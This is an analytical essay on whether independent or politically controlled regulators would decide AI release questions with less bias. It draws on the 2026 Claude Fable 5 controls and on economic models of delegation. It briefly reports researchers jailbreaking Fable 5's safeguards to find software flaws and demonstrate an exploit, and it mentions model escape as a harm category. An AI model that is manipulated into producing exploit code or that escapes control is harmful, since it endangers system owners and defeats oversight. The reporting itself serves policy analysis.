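# Would independent AI safety regulators be less biased than politically controlled ones?

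## What counts as independence and what counts as bias

Governments supervise risky industries in two main ways. Under political oversight, a minister, a president or a department makes the decisions, and elected politicians can instruct or dismiss the officials involved. An independent regulator, of which central banks are the best-known example, is a public body whose decisions elected politicians cannot direct and whose leaders they cannot easily dismiss. The choice became a practical one for artificial intelligence in 2026, when the US government began to intervene in releases by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters of an independent AI regulator often argue that it would decide with less bias than politicians would. People use both "independent" and "biased" to mean several different things, so testing that claim requires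 some care with both words.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human specialist. Banks and hospitals could use it to repair their systems, but criminals could use it to break in. The developer has added safeguards and wants to start selling access next week. Someone has to approve the release, delay it, or restrict it to trusted users.

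A similar decision came up in June 2026. On 9 June the US developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. On 12 June the government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

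The officials who made these choices all worked for the president. The Commerce Department issued the directive, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that it had ended. He wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A separate review process had begun ten days before the controls, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be to make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

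On paper that process is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. A White House official denied giving approvals for private companies' releases, in a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues the opposite in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Its main evidence, besides the Fable episode, is that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and opened it up only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July. The think tank's view is more convincing, because a developer that had just watched a competitor lose its product for over two weeks would find such a request hard to refuse.

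No independent regulator in the United States has power over frontier AI releases, so examples of independent regulation have to come from other industries. A typical US independent commission has five to seven members serving staggered terms that often outlast a president's. Traditionally, the president could dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty, but the Supreme Court sharply reduced that protection in 2026. Such a commission would study the Amazon report, test the safeguards and vote, and the president could object to the result but could not order a different one.

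Some arrangements combine political control with independence. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A political department would bring the case, and a judge whom no politician can instruct would decide it. The three main bills before Congress in December 2026 stay closer to political oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as creating a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. Under one of them, the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could personally block a release.

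### Independent of whom, and free to do what

A regulator can be independent of the government without being independent of the industry it oversees, and vice versa.

Six US AI developers that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors will be outside the government, but the developers will hire them, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to please the developer.

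The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has the reverse problem. When Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share unreleased models with the center, its director, Chris Fall, spoke of "independent, rigorous measurement science", as quoted by Gold (2026) in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. The center is independent of the developers in that they do not employ its staff, but it is not independent of the government, because it is part of the Commerce Department. Even its independence from industry is limited. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the center lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. Anthropic has since promised the government dedicated research teams and a "significant compute allocation" for testing. That help may well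 improve the tests, but the testers could lose it if they fall out with the company.

Both examples concern independence as it appears on an organisation chart, which can differ a good deal from how a body behaves in practice.

In central banking, a body has goal independence if it can choose its own target, and instrument independence if it can choose only how to reach a target that politicians have set. The Bank of England has instrument independence, because the government sets the inflation target and the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. For AI, the goal is a level of acceptable risk, and the instruments are tests, delays and restrictions. Anthropic's draft bill would fix much of the goal in law. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in losses or leave more than 50 people dead or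 badly hurt. The harm would also have to come through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A regulator applying that test could be free of political interference and still be unable to block a model that it expected to cause $500 million in damage.

A regulator can have wide discretion without being independent. The NSA director chooses the threshold for a covered frontier model, which is a large part of setting the goal, but works for a president who can appoint someone else.

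### Bias and where it comes from

Calling a regulator biased means comparing its decisions with those that would best serve the public over the long run, given the information available at the time. A regulator that approves a model on good evidence has therefore made the right decision, even if an attacker later misuses the model in a way nobody could have foreseen.

Regulatory bias is the average gap between a regulator's decisions and the benchmark. In the release example, the gap can be measured in days of delay. An overseer is biased towards leniency if, on average, it holds models back for less time than the benchmark, and towards strictness if it holds them back for longer. Because bias is an average, a single case cannot establish it. The Fable 5 order looks too strict if one accepts Anthropic's finding that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the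 same exploit demonstration. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that finding, and even an unbiased overseer would sometimes be too strict.

Four influences can push a regulator away from the benchmark. The most familiar is commercial influence, which usually pushes towards leniency because a developer earns nothing from a model it cannot sell. Occasionally it pushes towards strictness, because a company may welcome strict treatment of a rival. A regulator is captured when its decisions are steered towards the interests of the firms it regulates. Capture does not require bribery, and a regulator that depends on firms for its expertise can gradually become captured without noticing.

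Electoral incentives usually favour leniency as well. The economic gains from a release can arrive before the next election, while the disaster that a delay might prevent may never happen. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that President Trump sees the AI industry as an engine for the American stock market. But voters can weaken the incentive to be lenient. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The figure combines worries about electricity bills with worries about dangerous models, so it is weak evidence that voters want strict release decisions, but a politician could easily conclude from it that they do.

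The regulator's own mission tends to make it strict. An agency with a duty to prevent catastrophes gets no credit for the useful things a model would have done. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 shows the trade-off. The company trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests, which now blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. An agency charged only with stopping jailbreaks would count the first effect and ignore the second. Some governments may want a regulator that leans towards strictness, because it makes their promises of strict oversight easier to believe (economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency).

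Officials want to look competent to people who may later promote or hire them, which usually also makes them more cautious about approving models. If an approved model helps shut down a power grid, the public will learn who approved it. But probably nobody will blame a delay when the delayed model would have found the flaw that let attackers into a hospital. An official who hopes to work for a developer one day can have the opposite incentive.

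Of these four biases, independence from government directly weakens only the electoral one. It may leave commercial influence unchanged, and it may increase the mission's influence on decisions.

### Why an unbiased overseer can still decide badly

Being right on average is compatible with being badly wrong in most individual cases. Statisticians separate the two problems by measuring loss as the square of each gap between decision and benchmark. Average squared loss then equals the bias squared plus the variance, where the variance measures how widely the gaps scatter around their average. Suppose one overseer has no bias but poor information, so that its delays scatter around the benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 days, while a better-informed one runs 4 days too strict on average with a standard deviation of 3:

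0² + 10² = 100, against 4² + 3² = 25.

The biased overseer does four times better on this measure. An argument that independence reduces bias is therefore incomplete until it also covers information, and either kind of regulator could be better informed. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to test models' cyber capabilities, and an independent commission might struggle to get the intelligence that process relies on. But a specialist body whose members stay for years could build up knowledge that a department loses whenever an administration changes.

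Variance also captures favouritism, which an average can hide. An overseer that is harsh on companies it dislikes and lenient with its friends may have no bias on average across the industry. Favouritism was a concern in the Fable 5 case. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, found it hard to tell whether the controls were motivated by safety or by hostility to the company. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who holds back one company's model and lets through a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor.

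A weakness of squared loss is that it penalizes a week of needless delay as much as a release a week too early. If early releases can do far more damage than late ones, an overseer who is unsure of the facts should lean towards delay, and some of what looks like bias would be prudence.

### Why the benchmark is hard to observe

All of this assumes that someone can work out what the benchmark decision was, which is difficult for frontier AI, partly because the harms that matter most are so rare. Baker Botts notes that the incidents disclosed by leading developers had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. On that record, a regulator that had blocked every model could not be shown to have prevented more catastrophes than one that had approved every model. Aviation regulators could learn from crashes. Semafor's *View* compares AI today with the aeroplanes of the 1920s and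 says there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe, since safety evaluations depend on knowledge from past mistakes.

Experts also lack a common scale for the dangers they can test. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, which leaves governments without a standard for when to act. The company proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. A shared score would make decisions easier to compare, but it wouldn't settle how high a score justifies taking a model off the market.

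That last question is about values as much as facts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to the Associated Press. Someone who shares that estimate may think a 30-day delay is far too short for a powerful new model, while someone who thinks mainly of the hospitals waiting to patch their systems may think it is far too long. They would accuse the same regulator of opposite biases, and better data on cyberattacks would not settle their disagreement.

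Researchers who compare regulators tend to rely on what they can observe. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union on what the official documents provide, and does not estimate enforcement or results. Researchers can also test for bias indirectly, by checking whether an overseer treats similar models alike or whether its decisions shift as an election approaches. These checks require a public record of the rules and the reasons for decisions, but the White House does not plan to release the details of its review framework, according to Semafor.

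## Why a government might appoint a regulator who disagrees with it

A government might promise strict oversight in good faith, then find that keeping the promise no longer looks worthwhile once companies have acted on it. This problem, called time inconsistency, can arise even when the government knows which decision would serve the public best. One remedy, which the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed for central banks in 1985, is to give the decision to someone whose priorities differ from the government's.

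### Promises that stop being worth keeping

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built there. The government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees, and anyone who believed this would live somewhere else. But people can see that once a town stands on the plain, the government will want to protect it. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Everyone has acted sensibly at each step, but the result is worse than if building had been banned.

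Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but if a government did this every time, there would soon be too few new inventions.

Kydland and Prescott assume that the policymaker has the right goals, good information and full regard for the future. The problem arises because people act on the policy they expect, while the policymaker chooses afterwards and takes their actions as given. Deciding case by case would do no harm if expectations didn't influence those earlier actions, or if the actions didn't affect the outcome.

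A promise about AI safety could fail in the same way. If a government says it will hold back any powerful model until the developer has built good safeguards, developers who believe this will start work on safeguards early. Developers who doubt it will spend the money on capabilities instead, and will produce a model that banks and hospitals want but that has poor safeguards. The government must then choose between a costly delay and a risky release, and it may well choose the release.

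Economists have worked out the problem in most detail for inflation. Firms and workers often agree wages in advance, so a central bank can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) showed that once people learn to expect this, the country ends up with too much inflation and no less unemployment. The result requires some existing distortion, such as taxes, that keeps employment below its efficient level, because otherwise the central bank would have no reason to surprise people.

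### How the bias arises

Levine, Stern and Trillas (2003), in *Independent Utility Regulators*, set out the inflation problem in order to compare it with the regulation of telephone and power companies. In their model, employment depends on the difference between actual and expected inflation:

l = l̄ + ξ(π − πᵉ) − ε

Here l is employment, l̄ is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how much employment a surprise buys. The last term, ε, is a shock that nobody can foresee and that averages out to zero. The policymaker would like full employment, n, and no inflation, and so tries to keep this loss small:

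W = b(l − n)² + π²

The weight b measures how much the policymaker cares about employment compared with inflation. The gap between the employment the policymaker wants (n) and its normal level (l̄) is u = n − l̄.

People form their expectations before the policymaker acts. The shock then arrives, and the policymaker sees it and chooses inflation. The way to solve such a game is to start from the last move. With πᵉ already fixed, the policymaker's best choice is

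π = bξ(ξπᵉ + u + ε) / (1 + bξ²).

People can work this out too, so they expect the average of it. Setting πᵉ equal to that average gives πᵉ = bξu, and actual inflation is therefore

π = bξu + [bξ / (1 + bξ²)] × ε.

The second part is useful because it softens the effect of shocks on employment. The first part, b times ξ times u, is the average bias. People expect it, so employment stays at its normal level on average. The bias is larger when the policymaker cares more about employment, when surprises are more effective, or when the gap is wider, and it disappears if any of the three is zero. A policymaker who could make a binding promise before people formed their expectations would promise the response to shocks and leave out the bias.

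As an illustration, leniency towards AI developers can stand in for inflation, and economic growth for employment. Zero leniency is the standard the government promised. A shock is an event, such as a wave of cyberattacks, that does damage to growth that faster releases would help repair. This makes the strong assumption that leniency raises growth only when it takes people by surprise.

Let ξ, u and b all equal 1, and ignore shocks. If everyone believes the promise and the politician keeps it, the loss is 1, because growth stays one unit below what the politician wants. If they believe it and the politician breaks it, the politician's best choice is leniency of 0.5, which lowers the loss to 0.5. But people who foresee this temptation will expect leniency of 1. The politician then chooses 1, growth is no higher than if the promise had been kept, and the loss is 2.

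### Rogoff's conservative delegate

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to bind policymakers with rules. Levine and colleagues object that no rule can suit every event. They add that when a government revises a rule because it has learned something new, outsiders can't easily tell the revision from a broken promise.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, kept the discretion and changed who holds it. In Levine and colleagues' version, the order of moves becomes:

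1. The government, whose own weight on employment is bₘ, appoints a central banker with a different weight, b.
2. People form their expectations, knowing what kind of banker is in charge.
3. The shock arrives, and the banker chooses inflation.

The banker follows the formula for π above, using the banker's own b. The government judges the results by its own weight, so its expected loss is

E[W] = (bₘ + b²ξ²) × [u² + σ² / (1 + bξ²)²],

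where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. The b that makes this loss smallest satisfies

bu² + σ²(b − bₘ) / (1 + bξ²)³ = 0.

If b is above zero, the first term is positive, so the second must be negative, which requires b to be smaller than bₘ. The best banker therefore cares less about employment than the government does. But b cannot be zero, because the first term would then be zero and the second negative, so the two would not balance. In Rogoff's words, the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

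Two extreme cases show why. A banker who shares the government's priorities already responds to shocks exactly as the government wants, so making that banker slightly more conservative barely worsens the response and noticeably reduces the bias. A banker who cares only about inflation never reacts to shocks. Giving that banker a little concern for employment creates hardly any bias and makes the response much better.

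The AI illustration can now include shocks with a standard deviation of 2. The government's own weight is 1, and all the numbers are invented.

| Who decides | Average leniency | Loss from the growth gap | Loss from average leniency | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician (b = 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Moderately strict delegate (b = 0.53) | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 2.19 | 3.47 |
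| Absolutely strict delegate (b = 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Perfect commitment | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The best available delegate, with a weight of about 0.53, is still too lenient on average. The absolutely strict delegate has no bias but does worst of all, because it holds every model to the same standard even when hospitals are under attack and need a new model to repair their systems. Perfect commitment also has no bias, but it lets the overseer relax the standard in an emergency and tighten it when conditions are unusually good.

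This ranking depends on how large the shocks are. If their standard deviation were 1 instead of 2, the politician would do worst, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.00 for the absolutely strict delegate. The best delegate would have a weight of about 0.31 and a loss of 1.73. In this example, the politician and the absolutely strict delegate do equally well when the standard deviation is about 1.4. A very strict overseer can therefore suit a government that expects few surprises from AI, but a government that expects many should want an overseer closer to its own views.

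Levine and colleagues also suggest reading the weight b as a measure of independence. If the people who run a central bank are naturally very conservative, complete independence puts b near zero, and close government influence puts it near bₘ. Partial independence would then be best. The same could hold for a safety agency whose staff care about little except preventing disasters.

The model assumes a benevolent politician who knows as much as everyone else, so its case for delegation does not depend on politicians being corrupt, ignorant or worried about the next election. It also assumes that the government can commit to leaving the delegate alone, although it could not commit to a policy.

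### When the temptation is to be too strict

In the cases discussed so far, the government is tempted to relax. In utility regulation, it is tempted to be too tough on companies, so a different kind of delegate is useful.

A power or telephone company has to spend heavily on equipment that it cannot move or resell. Before the company invests, the government wants to promise prices high enough to repay the investment. Once the equipment is in place, the government can please customers by cutting prices until they cover only the company's ongoing costs. A company that foresees this will not invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

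Levine and colleagues model it over two periods. The company can invest an amount i in the first period, which lowers its fixed costs in the second from k to k − f(i). If the regulator could commit itself, it would set a second-period price, pC, that covered those lower costs and repaid the investment with interest. After the company has invested, the regulator would prefer a lower price, pR, that covered only the lower costs. If the company expects pR, it invests nothing, its costs stay high, and customers pay a third price, pD. The result is

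pR < pC < pD.

With the values from Levine and colleagues' simulations, customers have to contribute 0.76 towards fixed costs when the regulator keeps its promise. They would contribute only 0.52 if the regulator broke the promise after the company had invested. But if the company does not invest because it expects the regulator to break the promise to help customers, they end up worse off, contributing 1.00.

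The government can remedy this by appointing a regulator who is friendlier to the company than the government is. Such a regulator maximizes S + αU, where S is consumers' benefit minus what they pay, U is the company's profit, and α is the weight on profit. A government that values the two equally has an α of 1. In the simulations, investment stays at zero until α passes a threshold, because a regulator only slightly friendlier than the government still sets prices too low for the company to recover its investment. If α is raised much further, consumers lose more from high prices than they gain from the investment, and delegation does more harm than good.

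Whether a government would gain from a regulator stricter or more lenient than itself therefore depends on which promise it finds hard to keep. If it tends to relax safety rules, it would gain from a stricter regulator. If it tends to tighten them after companies have invested, a stricter regulator would make the problem worse, and the government would gain from one who is friendlier to industry.

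Governments could face either temptation with AI. The controls on Claude Fable 5 resembled a hold-up in some ways, because the government imposed them after Anthropic had paid to train and release the model. One episode does not show that the government was exploiting the company's investment, but a developer that expected to be treated this way regularly would have less reason to invest. A regulator chosen to fix one problem would tend to worsen the other, so a government prone to both might do better with a predictable regulator than with one who leans either way.

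A government that has to make similar decisions repeatedly may also keep its word without delegating, to protect its reputation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) finds that reputation can partly replace formal rules, but less well when policymakers discount the future heavily. *Utility price regulation and time inconsistency* (Levine, Stern and Trillas, 2005) concludes that hold-up in utilities is a more serious problem than time inconsistency in monetary policy. Reputation works poorly for utilities when equipment wears out slowly and demand grows slowly, because the government can then exploit old investment for years before it needs more.

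Frontier AI seems different because developers replace their models frequently and keep needing new computing capacity, so a government that mistreated them would see the effect on investment much sooner. The government's concern for its reputation might therefore protect AI developers better than it protects power companies, which would weaken the case for appointing a regulator friendly to industry.

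### Choosing a person, a contract or a target

Rogoff's approach relies on finding an official with the right priorities. *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) proposes changing the official's pay instead. In the paper's simplest model, the best contract ties the central banker's pay to actual inflation, which removes the inflation bias while preserving the best response to economic shocks.

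If the overseer in the AI illustration shares the politician's weight of 1, a penalty of 2 for each unit of leniency lowers the overseer's average leniency from 1 to 0. The penalty does not change how much the overseer relaxes when a shock arrives, so the expected loss is 3.00, the same as under perfect commitment and lower than the 3.47 under Rogoff's delegate.

A government can get the same result as the contract by assigning a target. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, proposed setting the target at the best inflation rate minus the expected bias. In the illustration, the target is leniency of −1, one unit stricter than the government wants. The overseer is tempted to exceed it by one unit on average, and so ends up at zero. This matches the contract because minimizing (π + 1)² means minimizing π² + 2π + 1, which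 is the original dislike of leniency, plus a penalty of 2 per unit, plus a constant.

Contracts and targets lose some of this advantage in less simple conditions:

- Chortareas and Miller (2000), in *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets*, show that part of the bias remains if the government cares about what the contract costs.
- al-Nowaihi and Levine point out that everyone involved may later gain from renegotiating a Walsh contract, which undermines it as a commitment. But the public can easily see a renegotiation, so a government that wants a reputation for keeping its word has a reason to avoid one.
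- If nobody is sure of the official's preferences, a contract does better than a target, according to the Bank of England paper *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, because a target then makes inflation more variable.
- Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, find that a conservative banker can still be worth having when the government can also use contracts and targets. In their model, workers and firms learn something about the coming shock before they sign wage agreements, so the bias itself varies from period to period.

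A contract that ties an official's pay to results is especially difficult to write for AI oversight. Statistical offices regularly publish inflation figures, but nobody publishes a measure of how lenient a regulator is. Catastrophes are so rare that pay based on them would hardly ever change, while pay based on smaller incidents, such as jailbreaks, would reward an official for blocking every model.

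A target is easier to write down. Legislators could, for example, set a lower threshold of expected damage for blocking a model than they thought ideal, and expect the overseer to apply it loosely. But Svensson's approach works only if the overseer misses the target. If a court made the overseer apply the threshold exactly as written, regulation would be stricter than the legislators thought ideal.

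Choosing the person needs no measurement, and a government can look at how a candidate has acted before, but the candidate may act differently in office. Levine and colleagues prefer a variant they call "as if" delegation, in which the law gives the regulator a duty to act conservatively. The government can then appoint people for their technical ability without guessing their private priorities. They see the European Central Bank as a good example of this legal duty, and the US Federal Reserve, with its emphasis on the personality of its head, as closer to Rogoff's original idea.

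### Does AI safety have this structure?

The argument applies to AI only if developers or their customers act on the rules they expect before the regulator decides. That seems likely, because good safeguards take time to build. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives some theoretical support. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and both adjust their safety spending in response to the legal minimum. A well-chosen minimum can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, because each can count on the other to invest, but one set too low can make the product less safe than it would be with no regulation.

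The argument also requires that the government gains from leniency mainly because people did not expect it. This is much less certain, because a relaxation that everyone foresees still saves developers money and gets products to customers earlier. If most of the growth comes from leniency itself rather than from surprise, the government faces an ordinary trade-off between growth and safety. It then has no credibility problem for a stricter regulator to fix, and such a regulator would give up more growth for safety than the government wants.

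The flood plain example probably fits AI better than the inflation example. Developers who expect a government to give way may put off preparing, which then gives the government a good reason to give way. This can happen even when the leniency is no surprise.

The European Union's decision in 2026 to postpone part of its AI Act is a possible example. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gave companies until August 2026 to meet its duties for many "high-risk" systems, including software for recruiting and evaluating employees (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The European Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and the member states approved the postponement on 29 June 2026 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

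The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. The deadline for systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

From the outside, this looks like time inconsistency. Legislators made a promise, gave companies two years to act on it, and withdrew it just before it would have begun to cost those companies money. Companies that prepared early had spent money that their competitors could keep for another 16 months.

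The postponement may also reward companies that rush risky products to market. Under the Act, a system already on sale when the duties begin is generally exempt unless the company changes it significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said the arrangement gave companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early. It is too early to know whether companies will behave as Caroli and Lagodinsky predicted.

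The Commission gives a different reason for delaying the high-risk AI rules. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that technical standards and guidelines had to be ready before the duties applied. "This is not about backing down from the rules," she added, in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer, doubted the Commission's claim that the new rules were friendly to innovation. But he agreed with it about the delay, which he thought inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

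If that is right, the late standards were a shock that even a perfectly committed legislature should respond to. Levine and colleagues described this difficulty, in which a sensible revision looks much like a broken promise from outside.

Both explanations can be true. Companies that expected a postponement had less reason to prepare, and Pala reports that worries about whether companies and regulators were ready helped to speed the law through. But companies could not have produced the official standards by preparing more, so their expectation of a postponement does not easily explain why the standards were missing. On balance, the missing standards are the more convincing reason for some delay, although they do not explain why legislators kept the exemption for systems already on sale.

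Other parts of the law are evidence against a general retreat from strict rules. It rolled back nothing already in force and added two new prohibitions, according to the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also did not defer the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers, as Sarah Pearce of the law firm K&L Gates notes. The postponement is therefore weak evidence about how Europe will treat the most capable systems.

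The original duties may also have been too strict, in which case easing them would bring the rules closer to the benchmark. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the Act for overregulation and complains that the changes were largely cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

A stricter regulator would probably have made little difference. The European Parliament and the member states changed the law, and an agency below them could not have stopped them. Even an agency with full control over the date might have postponed it, because enforcing duties without standards would have forced companies to guess what the law required.

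The new deadline will be a better test of the legislators' commitment than the old one was. If the standards are ready well before December 2027 and the legislators postpone the duties again, they will have lost their best excuse, which is that the standards weren't ready. Companies deciding now whether to prepare have to guess whether there will be another delay.

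## What a narrow safety mandate does to a regulator's judgement

A narrow mandate is a legal duty to pursue one goal, such as preventing catastrophic harm, with limited freedom to trade it off against others. One reason for governments to give a regulator such a duty, based on Rogoff's argument, is that a stricter regulator makes their promises easier to believe. But a narrow mandate also affects who wants to work for the regulator, how much they learn about the industry, and what they do with that knowledge.

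### Expertise against drift

Political scientists who study delegation usually start from the ally principle, the advice to delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to your own. If two agencies are equally well informed, the one whose preferences are closer to the politicians' will use its information more as they would.

An agency usually knows more than politicians do, and it usually wants something slightly different. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) uses the term "bureaucratic drift" for the possibility that the legislature gets a different policy from the one it wanted. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran analysed the trade-off between drift and expertise in *Delegating Powers* (1999).

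A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose strictness is the number of days of safety testing that a developer must complete before a release, and that half of all new models need 7 days and half need 13. The right strictness then has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A politician who can't tell the two kinds apart requires 10 days for every model and is always off by 3, for a squared loss of 9. An agency can tell them apart, but its staff may add extra days out of caution. Its squared loss is 4 if they always add 2 days, and 16 if they always add 4.

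Delegation therefore pays only if the agency's bias is smaller than the standard deviation of what the politician doesn't know, which here is 3 days. Legislators can improve on this by capping the number of days that the agency may demand:

| Who decides | Days for safer models (7 is right) | Days for riskier models (13 is right) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed politician | 10 | 10 | 9 |
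| Agency that adds 2 | 9 | 15 | 4 |
| Agency that adds 4 | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| Agency that adds 2, with a cap of 13 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| Agency that adds 4, with a cap of 13 | 11 | 13 | 8 |

With the cap, even the more cautious agency does better than the politician. A cap of 10 days would be too low, because that agency would demand 10 days for every model and its expertise would not affect its decisions. If an agency wants to add more than about 4.2 days, no cap makes it do better than the uninformed politician.

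Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, find that a similar arrangement, which they call threshold delegation, is optimal when the agent's bias is small. Laussel and Long (2019) recommend both a floor and a cap when voters delegate to a politician whose preferences they don't know, with more room between the two when circumstances are more uncertain. That room matters for AI because a new kind of model might need 20 days of testing, and a cap of 13 would then cause a loss of 49 on that model alone. The damage threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would have a similar effect to a cap.

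Politicians could instead keep the decision and ask the agency only for its findings. In the example, an agency that wants to add 2 days would report honestly. When a model needs 7 days, this agency would like 9, which is closer to the 7 it would get by telling the truth than to the 13 it would get by exaggerating. An agency that wants to add 4 days would like 11, which is closer to 13, so it would describe every model as risky. A politician who realised this would ignore its reports and set 10 days again. If a model could need any number of days between 7 and 13, the milder agency would be tempted to exaggerate a little too.

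### When a close ally is the wrong choice

Rogoff's central banker is one of the exceptions to the ally principle, because the government gains by choosing someone who disagrees with it. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) examines which assumptions the standard results rely on. Surprisingly few rely on risk aversion, which in these models means giving extra weight to large mistakes. The example above fits this finding, because the ranking stays the same if we don't square the gaps in days. The politician then loses 3, and the two agencies lose 2 and 4.

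Many more results depend on uncertainty being fixed, meaning that one unknown factor shifts the outcome of every policy by the same amount. An expert who learns that factor can then choose a policy that produces exactly the outcome they want. AI regulators may not be able to do this, because they may learn little about an untried safeguard from knowing how well one filter blocks requests for cyberattacks. A politician might then do better with an agency that understood the safeguard than with a more like-minded one that didn't.

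The simplest models also treat an agency as a single person. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* finds that adding a hierarchy is enough to undercut the ally principle. Suppose an agency's staff want to add 4 days, and the final decision falls halfway between their view and the director's. A politician who wants no days added should appoint a director who wants to subtract 4.

Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find further exceptions when an agent can face only a finite number of situations. In the testing example, if the law allowed only 7 days or 13 days, an agency that wants to add 1 day and one that wants to add 2 would both make the right choice, so the closer ally would have no advantage.

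### Why committed people become the experts

So far the agency has had its expertise from the start, but in practice officials have to acquire it. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, model why they would bother. Some officials in their model ("zealots") care about policy, while others ("slackers") care only about pay and effort. Learning is costly, and at least part of what an official learns, such as how the agency's own procedures work, is worth little in another job. The game has two periods:

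1. The legislature decides how far the official may depart from a standard policy.
2. The official decides whether to invest in expertise, then chooses a policy within those limits.
3. The official decides whether to stay. The legislature gives an official who stays more or less discretion, depending on whether that person invested.

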